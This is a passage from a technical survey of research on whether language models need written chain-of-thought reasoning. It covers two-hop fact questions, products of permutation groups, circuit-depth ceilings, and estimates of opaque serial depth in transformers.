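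As a last control, SOCRATES counts a two-hop question only if the model answers both single-fact questions correctly. Otherwise, a model that has never learned Adele's birth year would be marked wrong for lack of knowledge. If a model passes this check on 600 of 1,000 questions and gets the two-hop answer right on 120 of those 600, its score is 20%. A drawback is that each model is scored on a different set of questions, and a model with less knowledge may be tested mainly on famous facts.

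The researchers tested 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Without written steps, the best ones answered about 80% of the questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 5 to 6% when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two hops, so the number of hops can't explain the difference. An overall average would depend almost entirely on the mix of questions. Nine country questions for every year question would give about 73%, and the opposite mix about 13%.

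The 80% result is good evidence of latent reasoning, unless the proxy collection missed many direct links. The score on year questions suggests that the models needed written steps for most of those questions. Models of that time therefore needed written reasoning for some two-hop questions but not for others.

The filters also cast doubt on earlier results, since 85% of an earlier two-hop dataset turned out to be open to shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove direct shortcuts. Part of such a drop may occur because entities that never appear in a document with the answer are likely to be more obscure. A model may know an obscure fact well enough to state it when asked directly, but not well enough to use it inside a longer question. The filter would then make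 the questions harder in addition to removing shortcuts, much as the new number ranges in GSM-Symbolic made the arithmetic harder.

### Inventing the facts

Balesni and colleagues think it is too difficult to filter documents at the scale of a training corpus well enough to draw strong conclusions about memorization. They invented facts instead, so that no earlier document could link the first entity to the answer. Their model had to learn these facts in training and recall them later, whereas Saparov and He stated their invented categories in the prompt.

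The researchers generated 693 triplets, each made up of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Most of the names are ordinary English words because each had to be a single token for Llama 3. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about these people.

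| | 450 demonstrated triplets | 243 held-out triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Russ married to? | training | training |
| In which city was Hay born? | training | training |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (with written steps) | training | test |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (answer only) | training | test |

Each question appeared in 30 wordings, so there were 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples. The 450 demonstrated triplets gave the models practice in answering two-hop questions immediately, so a low score can't be due to an unfamiliar format.

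To guard against guessing and hidden steps, the researchers allowed the two open models to output only cities that were answers in the test set, and checked that a correct response didn't also contain the spouse's name. If every held-out triplet has its own city, a random guess from the list is right about 0.4% of the time.

For the two open models, the researchers also measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 243 cities has a loss of ln 243, or about 5.5. The researchers compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions, which can reveal partial knowledge that accuracy misses. If the correct answer for Russ is the city of Showing and the model ranks it only tenth, the model's answer counts as wrong, but its loss on Showing should still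 be lower than on a shuffled answer. Shuffling also controls for frequent answers, because a model that gives the same cities a high probability for every question has the same average loss either way.

All four models learned the single facts and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance, and throughout training the two open models' loss stayed about the same as with shuffled answers. In a separate comparison on Llama 3, leaving out the training examples with written steps, or all the two-hop examples, didn't change this.

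Taken alone, this result looks like a nearly ideal demonstration that the models needed to write out their reasoning. They knew the facts and had practiced the question format, no shortcut was available, and their accuracy fell from high to chance when they couldn't write.

### Two attempts to repair the failure

Balesni and colleagues then tested two explanations on Llama 3. The first is that the network's layers store the two facts in the wrong order. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, so it has to identify Hay before it reaches the layers that store Hay's birthplace. If those layers come earlier, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace.

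This can't be the only cause of the failure. If facts were stored at random depths, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers still forced the right order by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24. They then trained all layers on the two-hop examples and repeated the stages. The loss fell slightly but remained close to chance. Training in stages also weakened the model's recall of the single facts, so this was a somewhat unfair test of the explanation.

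The second explanation is that the model never works out the bridge. Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so a model can memorize "Showing" for Russ without representing Hay. Balesni and colleagues therefore added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in a middle layer when it read "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the held-out ones. It had apparently memorized which spouse went with each training question instead of learning to look the spouse up. They acknowledge that the objective also did not reward the model for using the spouse in a second look-up.

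### When invented facts do combine

Small changes to the experiment gave very different results.

| How the model got the facts | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training documents | invented | invented | chance |
| The same training document | invented | invented | above chance |
| The prompt | invented | invented | above chance |
| Fine-tuning for the first, pretraining for the second | invented | real | about 20% |

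In the same-document version, each training document stated the marriage and then the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues count the result as latent two-hop reasoning, but they note that this training makes the first person directly predictive of the city. The SOCRATES filter is meant to remove this same direct link, so the model may have answered without using the spouse at all. Putting facts about three other triplets between the two sentences lowered accuracy, and ten triplets reduced it to chance, although the loss was still better than chance.

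The version with the facts in the prompt is more convincing because the model had no training on these triplets. The prompt listed the target triplet among ten others, with the facts in random order. The model still had to combine two facts, but it could read both instead of recalling them.

The version with one real fact gives the strongest result. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on about 20 facts at a time that connect fictional people with real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked when that language was released or who created it. No earlier text connects this person to the creator of Scala. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. If all its correct answers came from pairs in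 which it could recall both facts, it combined the facts in about three in ten of those pairs. Its loss on the correct answers was also well below its loss on shuffled answers, so guessing frequent answers doesn't explain the result.

Balesni and colleagues are almost right that no shortcut could have produced this result, but one of their examples suggests a possible exception. They mention Finland as a possible country of birth for these people, and Virtanen is one of the most common Finnish surnames. If the names in the country set matched the countries, a model could have guessed the bridge from the surname. Invented names can therefore contain cues, but these wouldn't help with programming languages, so the main conclusion still holds.

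Their summary of the finding is also broader than the experiment. They write that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one is natural, but in every set the invented fact came before the real one. They did not test the reverse order, and later work suggests that order matters.

### Why separately taught facts may fail to combine

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from the bridge's two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. To answer a two-hop question silently, it must use the output of the first look-up as the input to the second, and the two internal forms may not match. Writing "Hay" down avoids this mismatch because the model can then read the name back in as ordinary text.

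Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested a similar idea on an eight-layer network trained from scratch on abstract facts. The training data included every fact individually, but its two-hop questions used only some of them. The network can therefore be tested on new two-hop questions with or without facts that appeared in the two-hop training questions.

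| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | reached 100% after long training |
| no | yes | improved later, and only partly |
| yes | no | stayed near chance |
| no | no | stayed near chance |

Only the second fact had to be one that the network had practiced combining. To find out why, the researchers replaced the network's internal representation of the bridge, which had formed by the fifth layer, with the representation of the same entity from a different fact. Late in training, the network often still gave the right answer, so it had come to represent an entity in much the same way wherever it appeared, and the first look-up therefore seems to work.

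The problem arises in the upper layers. When the network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output word. The upper layers learn to look up a fact from an internal representation only through two-hop examples, so they never learn to do this for facts that don't appear in one. To test this explanation, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on those facts in internal form, without two-hop questions, and accuracy on the failing types rose substantially. They also built a network that runs the same four layers twice, so that the layers that learn the single facts also handle the second step. This network generalized to all four types.

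This could explain the main contrast in the invented-fact experiments, though that means extending a result from a small network to much larger ones. For the 243 held-out triplets, neither fact appeared in a two-hop example, which corresponds to the last row of the table. Llama 3 may well have had to combine the fact of who created Scala with other facts during pretraining, which corresponds to the second row. If the explanation is right, a model should fail on questions that combine a real first fact with an invented second one. A researcher could test this by teaching a model fictional facts about real people, then asking for those facts in questions that identify each person by a film they directed.

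The failure also occurs with larger sets of facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used a population of 100,000 people and questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For a held-out group, models answered single-fact questions with up to 97% accuracy but almost always failed to combine the facts, even when they had answered both single questions correctly.

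Teaching new facts differently can make them usable. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) compares methods for overwriting a fact inside a model, so that a question that used to lead to one bridge should now lead to another. After each edit, the researchers checked whether the model's internal state at the bridge looked more like the new entity or the old one. With three methods that don't directly adjust this state, models correctly answered 36% to 45% of two-hop questions when the bridge looked like the new entity in most of the layers examined, and 14% to 24% otherwise. The researchers' own method, LEGIBLE, trains the bridge to look like the new entity, and models edited with its stronger setting answered 71% correctly.

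The models seem to have already known the new entities, so these questions resemble the ones about Scala more than those about Hay. The two tests used different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But given the 71% score, the 20% for Llama 3 may be due more to how the researchers taught the facts than to a limit of the model.

Real facts can have the same problem. The researchers tested 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could recall, using the logit lens, a technique that reads a middle layer as if it were the final output. Where the text stated the fact, the right entity was among the model's top ten candidates for 78% of the facts. At the bridge of a two-hop question, this was true for at most 0.1%. This suggests that the model seldom represented the bridge there the way it represents an entity it has just read, which could explain why it often failed to combine facts it knew.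 The bridge may still have been present in another form, which the logit lens can miss.

### Spurious successes and spurious failures

Balesni and colleagues conclude from their results that experiments can mislead in two ways. In a spurious success, a model appears to reason but gets the correct answer from memorization or a shortcut. In a spurious failure, the artificial setup causes a wrong answer that looks like a limit of the model. Inventing the facts removed the spurious successes, but the first experiment then suggested that models can't combine two facts without writing out their reasoning, which later experiments contradicted.

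A model sees real facts more often, and in more varied contexts, than invented ones. Lennon appears in thousands of texts, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as its subject. Hay appears only in reworded versions of two sentences and, for the held-out triplets, never in a text that combines the two. The researchers defend fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining because both produce the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". This shared weakness makes invented facts reasonable for finding problems, but it doesn't show that every failure with them carries over to real facts.

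If a model combines an invented fact with another fact it learned separately, that is strong evidence of latent reasoning, because few other explanations remain. A failure with invented facts is weak evidence that the model needs written reasoning, since it might have succeeded if the facts had been taught differently. Vompa and Tammet met a similar problem in SimpleLogic, where removing shortcuts left some networks with no usable signal to learn from. The low scores on the year questions in SOCRATES are better evidence of a need for written reasoning, because those facts came from ordinary pretraining.

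A model may also use both routes at once. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis that found internal circuits for both true two-hop reasoning and shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. Asking whether the model reasoned or took a shortcut may therefore be misleading, even for a single correct answer.

### Later models and longer chains

Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, on real facts. They drew 1,500 questions for each combination of model and question type from a public set of 71,569. One example is "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" To limit guessing, they removed questions that a model could answer without the first entity or without the first relation. As in SOCRATES, they scored only questions for which the model knew both facts. They left out models trained to reason at length because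 they couldn't always stop those models from writing a chain of thought.

Every model family was more accurate with written steps than without them, and many models scored zero without them on most types of question. The gap seemed to narrow in larger models, but this test had no co-occurrence filter and larger models can memorize more direct links, so the narrowing may reflect better recall. Balesni and colleagues say that success on these questions can't be confidently attributed to reasoning.

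In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning turned off. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, with 200 chains of each length. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" Each model answered with the facts in the prompt, in its memory, or both. When a model had to rely on memory, the researchers used only chains for which it had memorized every fact.

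For the prompt condition, they gave every entity an invented name and added 16 decoy chains with the same relations. A model that picked the end of one of the 17 chains at random would be right about 6% of the time. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, the three models the paper reports in most detail, solved 100% of the two-hop chains and at least 94% of the three-hop chains. No stored fact could have helped them, so this is strong evidence that these models can combine three stated facts without writing out their reasoning. Longer chains were much harder. Kimi fell to 81% at four hops and 29% at six, while DeepSeek was no better than chance by five hops.

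The same models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. Some of these correct answers may have come from shortcuts. The researchers removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbors in the chain, and those in which an earlier name contains a later one, as "University of Oxford" contains "Oxford". But a document can still mention two entities that Wikidata doesn't link. Wikidata has no direct link between Jaws and 1946, yet any biography of Steven Spielberg is likely to mention the film and his year of birth. The paper also doesn't describe a check for whether models simply give frequent answers when the facts come from memory, such as asking the question without the first entity.

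Accuracy was highest when the prompt stated the facts under their real names, reaching 36% to 71% at six hops, compared with 4% to 29% for invented names and 2% to 6% for memory alone. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the model using both the prompt and its memory. Part of the gain could also come from better guessing, because real names bring back cues that the invented names had removed. For example, a model that fails to follow all six steps from a Japanese film may still prefer a Japanese name among the 17 possible answers.

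In a second test in *ImplicitHop*, the prompt lists the links in a random graph of 50 to 60 nodes, and the model has to name a node exactly k links from a starting node. Each node has three links on average. About 14% of the other nodes are exactly two links from the start and about 25% are exactly three links away, so the guessing baseline is higher for three hops than for two.

| Distance from the starting node | Expected score for naming another node at random | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron |
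|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 6% | 99–100% |
| 2 links | 14% | 9–40% |
| 3 links | 25% | 12–24% |

At three links, none of the three models did better than naming nodes at random, so the best model's 24% is not evidence that it could sometimes search three steps ahead. Scores below the random level may mean that a model often named a node that was too close, such as a direct neighbor.

The same models solved all the two-hop chains from Wikidata when the facts were in the prompt, so two hops can be far harder in one task than in another. Each fact in a chain leads to only one next entity. In the graph, a node has several neighbors, the model can follow a link in either direction, and it has to rule out nodes it could also reach by a shorter path.

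Detkov and colleagues ran their tests only with reasoning off, so the low scores don't show how many failures could be fixed by written steps. Written steps could fix many of the failures on questions from memory, where the models knew every fact. Running the same chains with the first entity missing would show how much of the 37% to 64% on two-hop questions came from guessing, and running them with reasoning on would show how many of the remaining questions needed written steps.

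## Products of permutations, where shortcuts can be bounded by proof

The checks described so far can only detect shortcuts that someone has thought of. For one family of tasks, researchers can prove a limit on a whole class of shortcuts, including ones nobody has found. In these tasks, the model must find the result of applying several permutations, or rearrangements, one after another.

### Three rearrangements of five letters

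The first two steps in this example come from *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), and this report adds the third.

| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | ABCDE |
| 1 | Swap the first and fourth letters | DBCAE |
| 2 | Move the third letter to the end | DBAEC |
| 3 | Swap the first and second letters | BDAEC |

The single rearrangement that turns ABCDE directly into BDAEC is the product of the three steps, which are called its factors. Their order matters. Without step 2, doing step 1 and then step 3 gives BDCAE, while doing step 3 and then step 1 gives DACBE. A model therefore can't combine the factors in any order, as it could with the numbers in many of the arithmetic chains.

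A set of permutations forms a group if combining any two of them, or undoing one, gives a permutation in the set. All 120 rearrangements of five objects form the group S5. In most of the experiments below, a network reads a sequence of permutations, one token each, and has to name their product. Even with only eight permutations drawn from a group of 60, there are about 168 trillion possible sequences, so a network can't have stored all the answers.

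Suppose the generator draws each factor independently, with all 120 permutations equally likely. For any factor g, let a be the combined effect of the factors before it and b the combined effect of those after it, so the product is a, then g, then b. Given a and b, each possible product comes from exactly one g, which we can find by undoing a and b. Since g is equally likely to be any of the 120 permutations, so is the product, whatever the other factors are.

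This guarantees that all answers are equally likely, and that a model that ignores even one factor has exactly a 1 in 120 chance of being right. The ten-label map had no such guarantee because its generator applied the same map four times instead of drawing a new one for each step.

### Parity and other partial answers

The guarantee doesn't cover a model that uses partial information about every factor. Every permutation is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. In the example, steps 1 and 3 are odd, and step 2 is even because it takes two swaps. The product is even if the number of odd factors is even, so a model can tell whether the product is even or odd by counting the odd factors, without tracking where any letter goes.

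Half of the 120 permutations in S5 are even and half are odd. A model that computes the parity of the product can rule out one half and guess among the remaining 60, which doubles the guessing baseline from 1/120 to 1/60. This is even easier if every sampled factor is a single swap, because the length of the sequence alone then gives the parity.

The 60 even permutations form a group called A5. Every factor and product in A5 is even, so parity doesn't narrow down the answer, and the guessing baseline stays at 1/60.

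Shortcuts reveal more of the answer in other groups. In Z60, which is addition modulo 60, order doesn't matter, so a model can get the whole answer by adding up the factors. A4 × Z5, which also has 60 elements, is in between, because counting narrows the answer to four candidates.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer never needs as many layers as there are factors for such tasks, because it can combine neighbors in parallel. It can multiply the first factor by the second and the third by the fourth, then combine those results, and so on. A sequence of 100 factors takes seven rounds, and doubling the length adds one more.

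For some groups, called solvable, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the product. A solvable group breaks down in stages into parts in which order doesn't matter. For example, the six rearrangements of three objects correspond to the rotations and flips of a triangle, and each flip reverses the direction of the rotations around it. A network can count the flips, give each rotation the right sign and add everything up. Lin and colleagues' arithmetic chains have the same structure, since a subtracted variable reverses the sign of everything before it. A network with a fixed number of layers could therefore, in principle, solve them at any length.

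A5 is the smallest group that isn't solvable, and S5 contains it. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can compute products in a non-solvable group at every length, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. Circuits in TC⁰ have a fixed depth, and their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. In NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

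Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut, even if it is always correct. Parity is a shortcut in the narrower sense used for the earlier tasks.

### Which methods do trained networks find?

These theorems establish which solutions exist but not whether training finds them. Liu and colleagues trained networks similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on sequences of 100 inputs from 19 different tasks. For every task, including A5 and S5, at least one network scored above 99% on new sequences without using written steps. They report the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable, so a single failed run would have been weak evidence that a network couldn't do the task.

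The solutions were also fragile. On a task where the network had to tell whether a sequence contained an even or odd number of ones, accuracy fell when the test sequences had more or fewer ones than was usual in training. The network had probably learned to count the ones and then look up whether the count was even, which fails for counts it has rarely seen. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. A network that wrote out its intermediate results and attended mainly to recent results kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

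Li and colleagues looked inside networks trained on products of 100 permutations. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, and trained it on 900,000 sequences to name the product after every factor. The number of products the network had finished roughly doubled from layer to layer, as it would if the network combined neighboring groups of factors. They found no evidence that it multiplied from left to right, one factor per layer, which would have made that number rise steadily with depth.

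Some of the networks first used the parity shortcut. In their early layers, parts of the attention mechanism focused on the odd factors. The parity of the product could be read from the activations much earlier in the network than the product itself. During training, these networks learned to get the parity right over the whole sequence before they learned the products. The other networks learned both together and usually did better on sequences longer than those in training.

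Small details of training decided which method a network learned. Changing only the order of the training data could change the method, and training first on parity pushed networks toward the parity method. If a task allows a partial answer, some networks will therefore probably use it. In S5, knowing only the parity raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, so this may be hard to detect from accuracy.

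### The ceiling of a task

Parity helps in S5, but a better shortcut may exist. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility by treating one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token, as a circuit. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because the number of layers stays the same. Earlier work had shown that a circuit in TC⁰ can compute any such pass if the model stores each number with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. He and colleagues call such circuits shallow.

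The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For inputs of length n, they fix a maximum depth d and a maximum size nˢ, and define

ceiling(n, d, s) = the largest value of P[C(x) = y(x)] over all circuits C within these limits.

Here x is a random input from the sampling distribution, y(x) is its correct answer, and P is a probability. The limit on circuit size matters because a large enough circuit could store every answer for a given input length. The ceiling is a guessing baseline like those for the earlier tasks, except that it covers every shallow method instead of the few a researcher has tried.

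He and colleagues then define three degrees of seriality, from weakest to strongest. Seriality here means how much of a task must happen one step after another.

| Degree | What holds for shallow circuits on long inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently serial | Each one fails on at least one input | A5, even if nearly all factors do nothing |
| Average-case serial | Each one fails on at least a fixed share of random inputs | S5 with uniform factors |
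| Maximally serial | None does noticeably better than guessing | A5 with uniform factors |

As the sequences get longer, the ceiling approaches 1/60 for both S5 and A5. For S5, this means that no shallow method does noticeably better than the parity shortcut. For A5, 1/60 is the chance of guessing correctly at random. Both results depend on an unproved assumption described below. The ceiling for Z60 and A4 × Z5 is 100% because both groups are solvable.

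### Hard tasks with easy random instances

Theorems about what transformers cannot do often guarantee only that a method fails on some input, which may almost never come up. He et al. illustrate this with a sampling distribution for A5 in which nearly every sequence has at most three factors other than the identity. A shallow circuit can find these factors, look up their product and be right almost every time. The task is still inherently serial, because sequences with many non-identity factors remain possible.

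A generator could easily do this by accident. Suppose a puzzle has 100 moves, and each move has a 99% chance of leaving everything in place. About 98% of the puzzles then have at most three moves that change anything. A model could score about 98% without written steps, even though the task belongs to a family that theorists consider hard.

With uniform factors, a random instance of A5 is about as hard as the hardest one. The reason is that anyone can disguise a given problem as a random one. Take three factors g₁, g₂ and g₃, draw four random permutations h₀ to h₃, and write h⁻¹ for the permutation that undoes h. The disguised factors are

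h₀⁻¹g₁h₁, h₁⁻¹g₂h₂ and h₂⁻¹g₃h₃.

When we multiply the disguised factors h₀⁻¹g₁h₁, h₁⁻¹g₂h₂ and h₂⁻¹g₃h₃, h₁ cancels against h₁⁻¹ and h₂ against h₂⁻¹, which leaves h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂g₃)h₃. Someone who knows h₀ and h₃ can then recover the original product, g₁g₂g₃. The disguised factors are uniformly random, so whoever solves the disguised problem learns nothing about the original.

If a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random A5 sequences, we could disguise the hardest sequence in many ways, run the circuit on every version and compare its answers. With enough versions, we could use its small advantage to identify the correct product. All of this can happen in parallel, so the combined circuit would still be shallow, and it would solve every A5 sequence. If no shallow circuit can do that, none can do noticeably better than guessing on random sequences. A related 2013 result by Miles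 and Viola already implied this bound, and He and colleagues give their own proof.

Comparing the answers works in A5 because the group has no partial answer like parity. In S5, a circuit that computed only the parity would beat random guessing, but comparing its answers on any number of versions would give us only the parity.

### The necessity theorem

He and colleagues' necessity theorem says that if we replace a model's written reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, the model's accuracy can't be higher than the ceiling. The proof has three steps:

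1. The model writes its reasoning as usual, and we replace it with, for example, a row of filler tokens or a copy of the question. The original reasoning can no longer affect the answer.
2. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement text from the question. A second shallow circuit can do the forward pass that turns the question and this text into an answer.
3. Two shallow circuits in a row are still a shallow circuit, so their accuracy is at most the ceiling.

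The proof applies to every transformer, however it was trained. It also covers answers of several tokens, as long as the number of tokens is fixed. It gives a theoretical reason to expect the 2023 result in which rows of periods didn't improve accuracy, because filler adds width to the computation but no depth, so it can help only with work that a model can do in parallel.

The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but the upper bound for A5 does. He and colleagues assume that, for every sufficiently large length, each shallow circuit gets at least one A5 sequence wrong. This is slightly stronger than assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which guarantees such failures only at infinitely many lengths. Under the weaker assumption, their bound would hold only at infinitely many lengths, not at every sufficiently large one.

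Under the assumption, any accuracy above 1/60 that a transformer achieves on long A5 sequences comes from its written reasoning. Better prompts or further training could not change this, though they can raise the no-CoT accuracies measured on other tasks. A random guess is still correct with probability 1/60 (about 0.017), which is above Bürger and colleagues' threshold of 0.01.

### Small networks with and without written products

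He and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers with two, four or eight layers. They trained one set of networks to write the running product after every factor. The four-layer networks in this set had perfect accuracy on A5 products of every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

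This drop is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems, because accuracy also fell to the guessing level on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 100%. Networks trained to copy the answer from their written steps fail without them, whether or not the task requires such steps. A drop in accuracy after removing a model's reasoning shows that the model relied on it, but not that another model, or the same one trained differently, would need it.

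Networks trained to answer without written products make a better test. The table shows how accurate four-layer networks of this kind are on sequences of 128 factors.

| Group | Chance of a lucky guess | Ceiling | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1.7% | 100% | about 100% |
| A4 × Z5 | 1.7% | 100% | about 25% |
| S5 | 0.8% | 1.7% | about 1.7% |
| A5 | 1.7% | 1.7% | about 1.7% |

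The networks learned the part of the answer that can be determined by counting and guessed the rest. For S5 and A5, a shallow circuit can do no better on long sequences. For A4 × Z5, a shallow circuit can compute the full answer, but training didn't find that solution. From the 25% result alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the remaining 75% requires written steps.

Telling 0.8% accuracy from 1.7% takes a large test set. He and colleagues used 10,000 sequences, which gives a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points at 1.7% accuracy, so they could see which S5 networks had learned the parity. All eight had learned it at length 128, but only five had at length 64.

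The networks in the table also needed the correct product at every position during training. When they received only the final answer, they did no better than guessing on any of the four groups, even on Z60 with eight factors.

In another experiment, four-layer networks wrote down only some of the running products, such as every second or fourth one. None did better than guessing, and He et al. conclude that written reasoning helps only when its length grows with the input. But a network that writes every second product only has to multiply by two new factors at a time, and networks of the same depth tracked about 30 factors without writing when they had the correct product at every position. The failure with every second product therefore looks like a training problem rather than a limit of the network.

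### Open models on the same products

He and colleagues also gave A5 products to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object, listed some rotations, and stated where each rotation leads from every orientation. The model had to name the final orientation. The table shows the largest model's percentage accuracy, first with its written reasoning and then with filler of the same length.

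| Group | 4 rotations | 6 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62 / 1 | 37 / 2 | 29 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| Z60 | 60 / 1 | 32 / 2 | 14 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 65 / 3 | 45 / 3 | 24 / 1 | 4 / 3 |

The researchers had expected filler to reduce accuracy very little on the two solvable groups, but they report that they were wrong. The model needed its written steps about as much for addition modulo 60 as for A5, so the difference between the groups can't explain the result. One likely reason is that the orientation names hide the addition. The ceiling of 100% applies to circuits with the group's structure built in, while Qwen3 had to follow the entries of an unfamiliar table.

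At these lengths, the theorem doesn't predict a drop even for A5, since small networks can track far more than four factors without writing out steps. The low scores are empirical evidence about one family of models and one prompt format. The fall from 62% to 4% with written reasoning is also hard to interpret, because He and colleagues limited the reasoning to 2,048 tokens, and longer problems may have needed more.

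On MATH-500, where the ceiling on accuracy without written reasoning is unknown, replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, which He et al. describe as the part they solve without serial computation. Some of these answers could be recalled instead, because an earlier Qwen model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word.

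### How long is long enough?

The ceiling for A5 applies to all sequences beyond a certain length, which depends on the network's depth and size. Nobody has calculated that length for an actual model, but experiments with small networks give some idea of how it grows. The table shows how many factors of an A5 sequence those networks could track without writing.

| Layers | Factors tracked |
|---|---|
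| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Each doubling of the layers multiplied the number of factors the networks could track by almost four. The networks tracked many more factors than they had layers, which fits the grouping method that Li and colleagues found. With eight layers, accuracy was 88.6% on sequences of 64 factors. Three data points are too few to predict what a model with 60 or 100 layers could do, but some transformers can clearly compute a ten-factor A5 product.

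Parity is an even clearer warning that a proven limit may not matter at the lengths tested. A transformer that stores each number with a fixed number of bits, however long the input, can do no better than guess the parity of a long enough sequence of zeros and ones. This theorem relies on no unproved assumption, and real models do use a fixed number of bits. Yet He and colleagues' small networks, answering without written steps, scored at least 99.7% on parity in 15 of 18 runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the sequences had at most 256 digits, which is too short for the limit to apply.

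The bounds also apply only to models that do a fixed number of sequential steps per token, such as transformers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares transformers with Gated DeltaNet, in which each layer also passes a running state from one token to the next, so the number of sequential steps grows with the input. In theory, one version of Gated DeltaNet can compute products in any finite group, including S5, at any length without writing anything. In practice, networks with such layers generalized only to a limited extent to longer S5-type problems.

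Unlike the transformers in the two earlier studies, the paper's transformers did not learn these problems even at the lengths they trained on. The paper also reports that the scores of Gemini, Claude and GPT models on its hardest problems fall to almost zero as the sequences get longer. These scores alone don't show whether the problems need written steps or are too long for the models to solve even with them.

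### Opaque serial depth

A different approach is to calculate how many steps in a row an actual model could do between one written token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) call this number the opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They represent the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and mark the points that people can read, which for an ordinary language model are its tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through such a point, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

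Finding the shallowest circuit for a task is usually too hard, but any circuit that performs the task gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate how to count depth using a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because two pairs can be added at the same time.

| Part of the network | Operations in a row | Depth |
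|---|---|---|
| First layer | multiply, apply the activation function | 2 |
| Second layer | multiply, add four numbers, apply the activation function | 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The same calculation for Google's Gemma 3 models gives a depth of at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, each at its maximum input length. Doubling the input length adds only 20 to the larger model's depth.

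*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for what counts as a readable point. The model must have learned its tokens from material people can understand, such as text, code or images. Its developers must not have added other kinds of output, or changed the model so that it reads its tokens as a different kind of data. Ordinary later training doesn't change what counts as readable, even if it makes the written reasoning hard to follow. Anyone who knows a model's design can therefore work out its depth before training begins, but a low depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning.

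For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per token in each layer and an input of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

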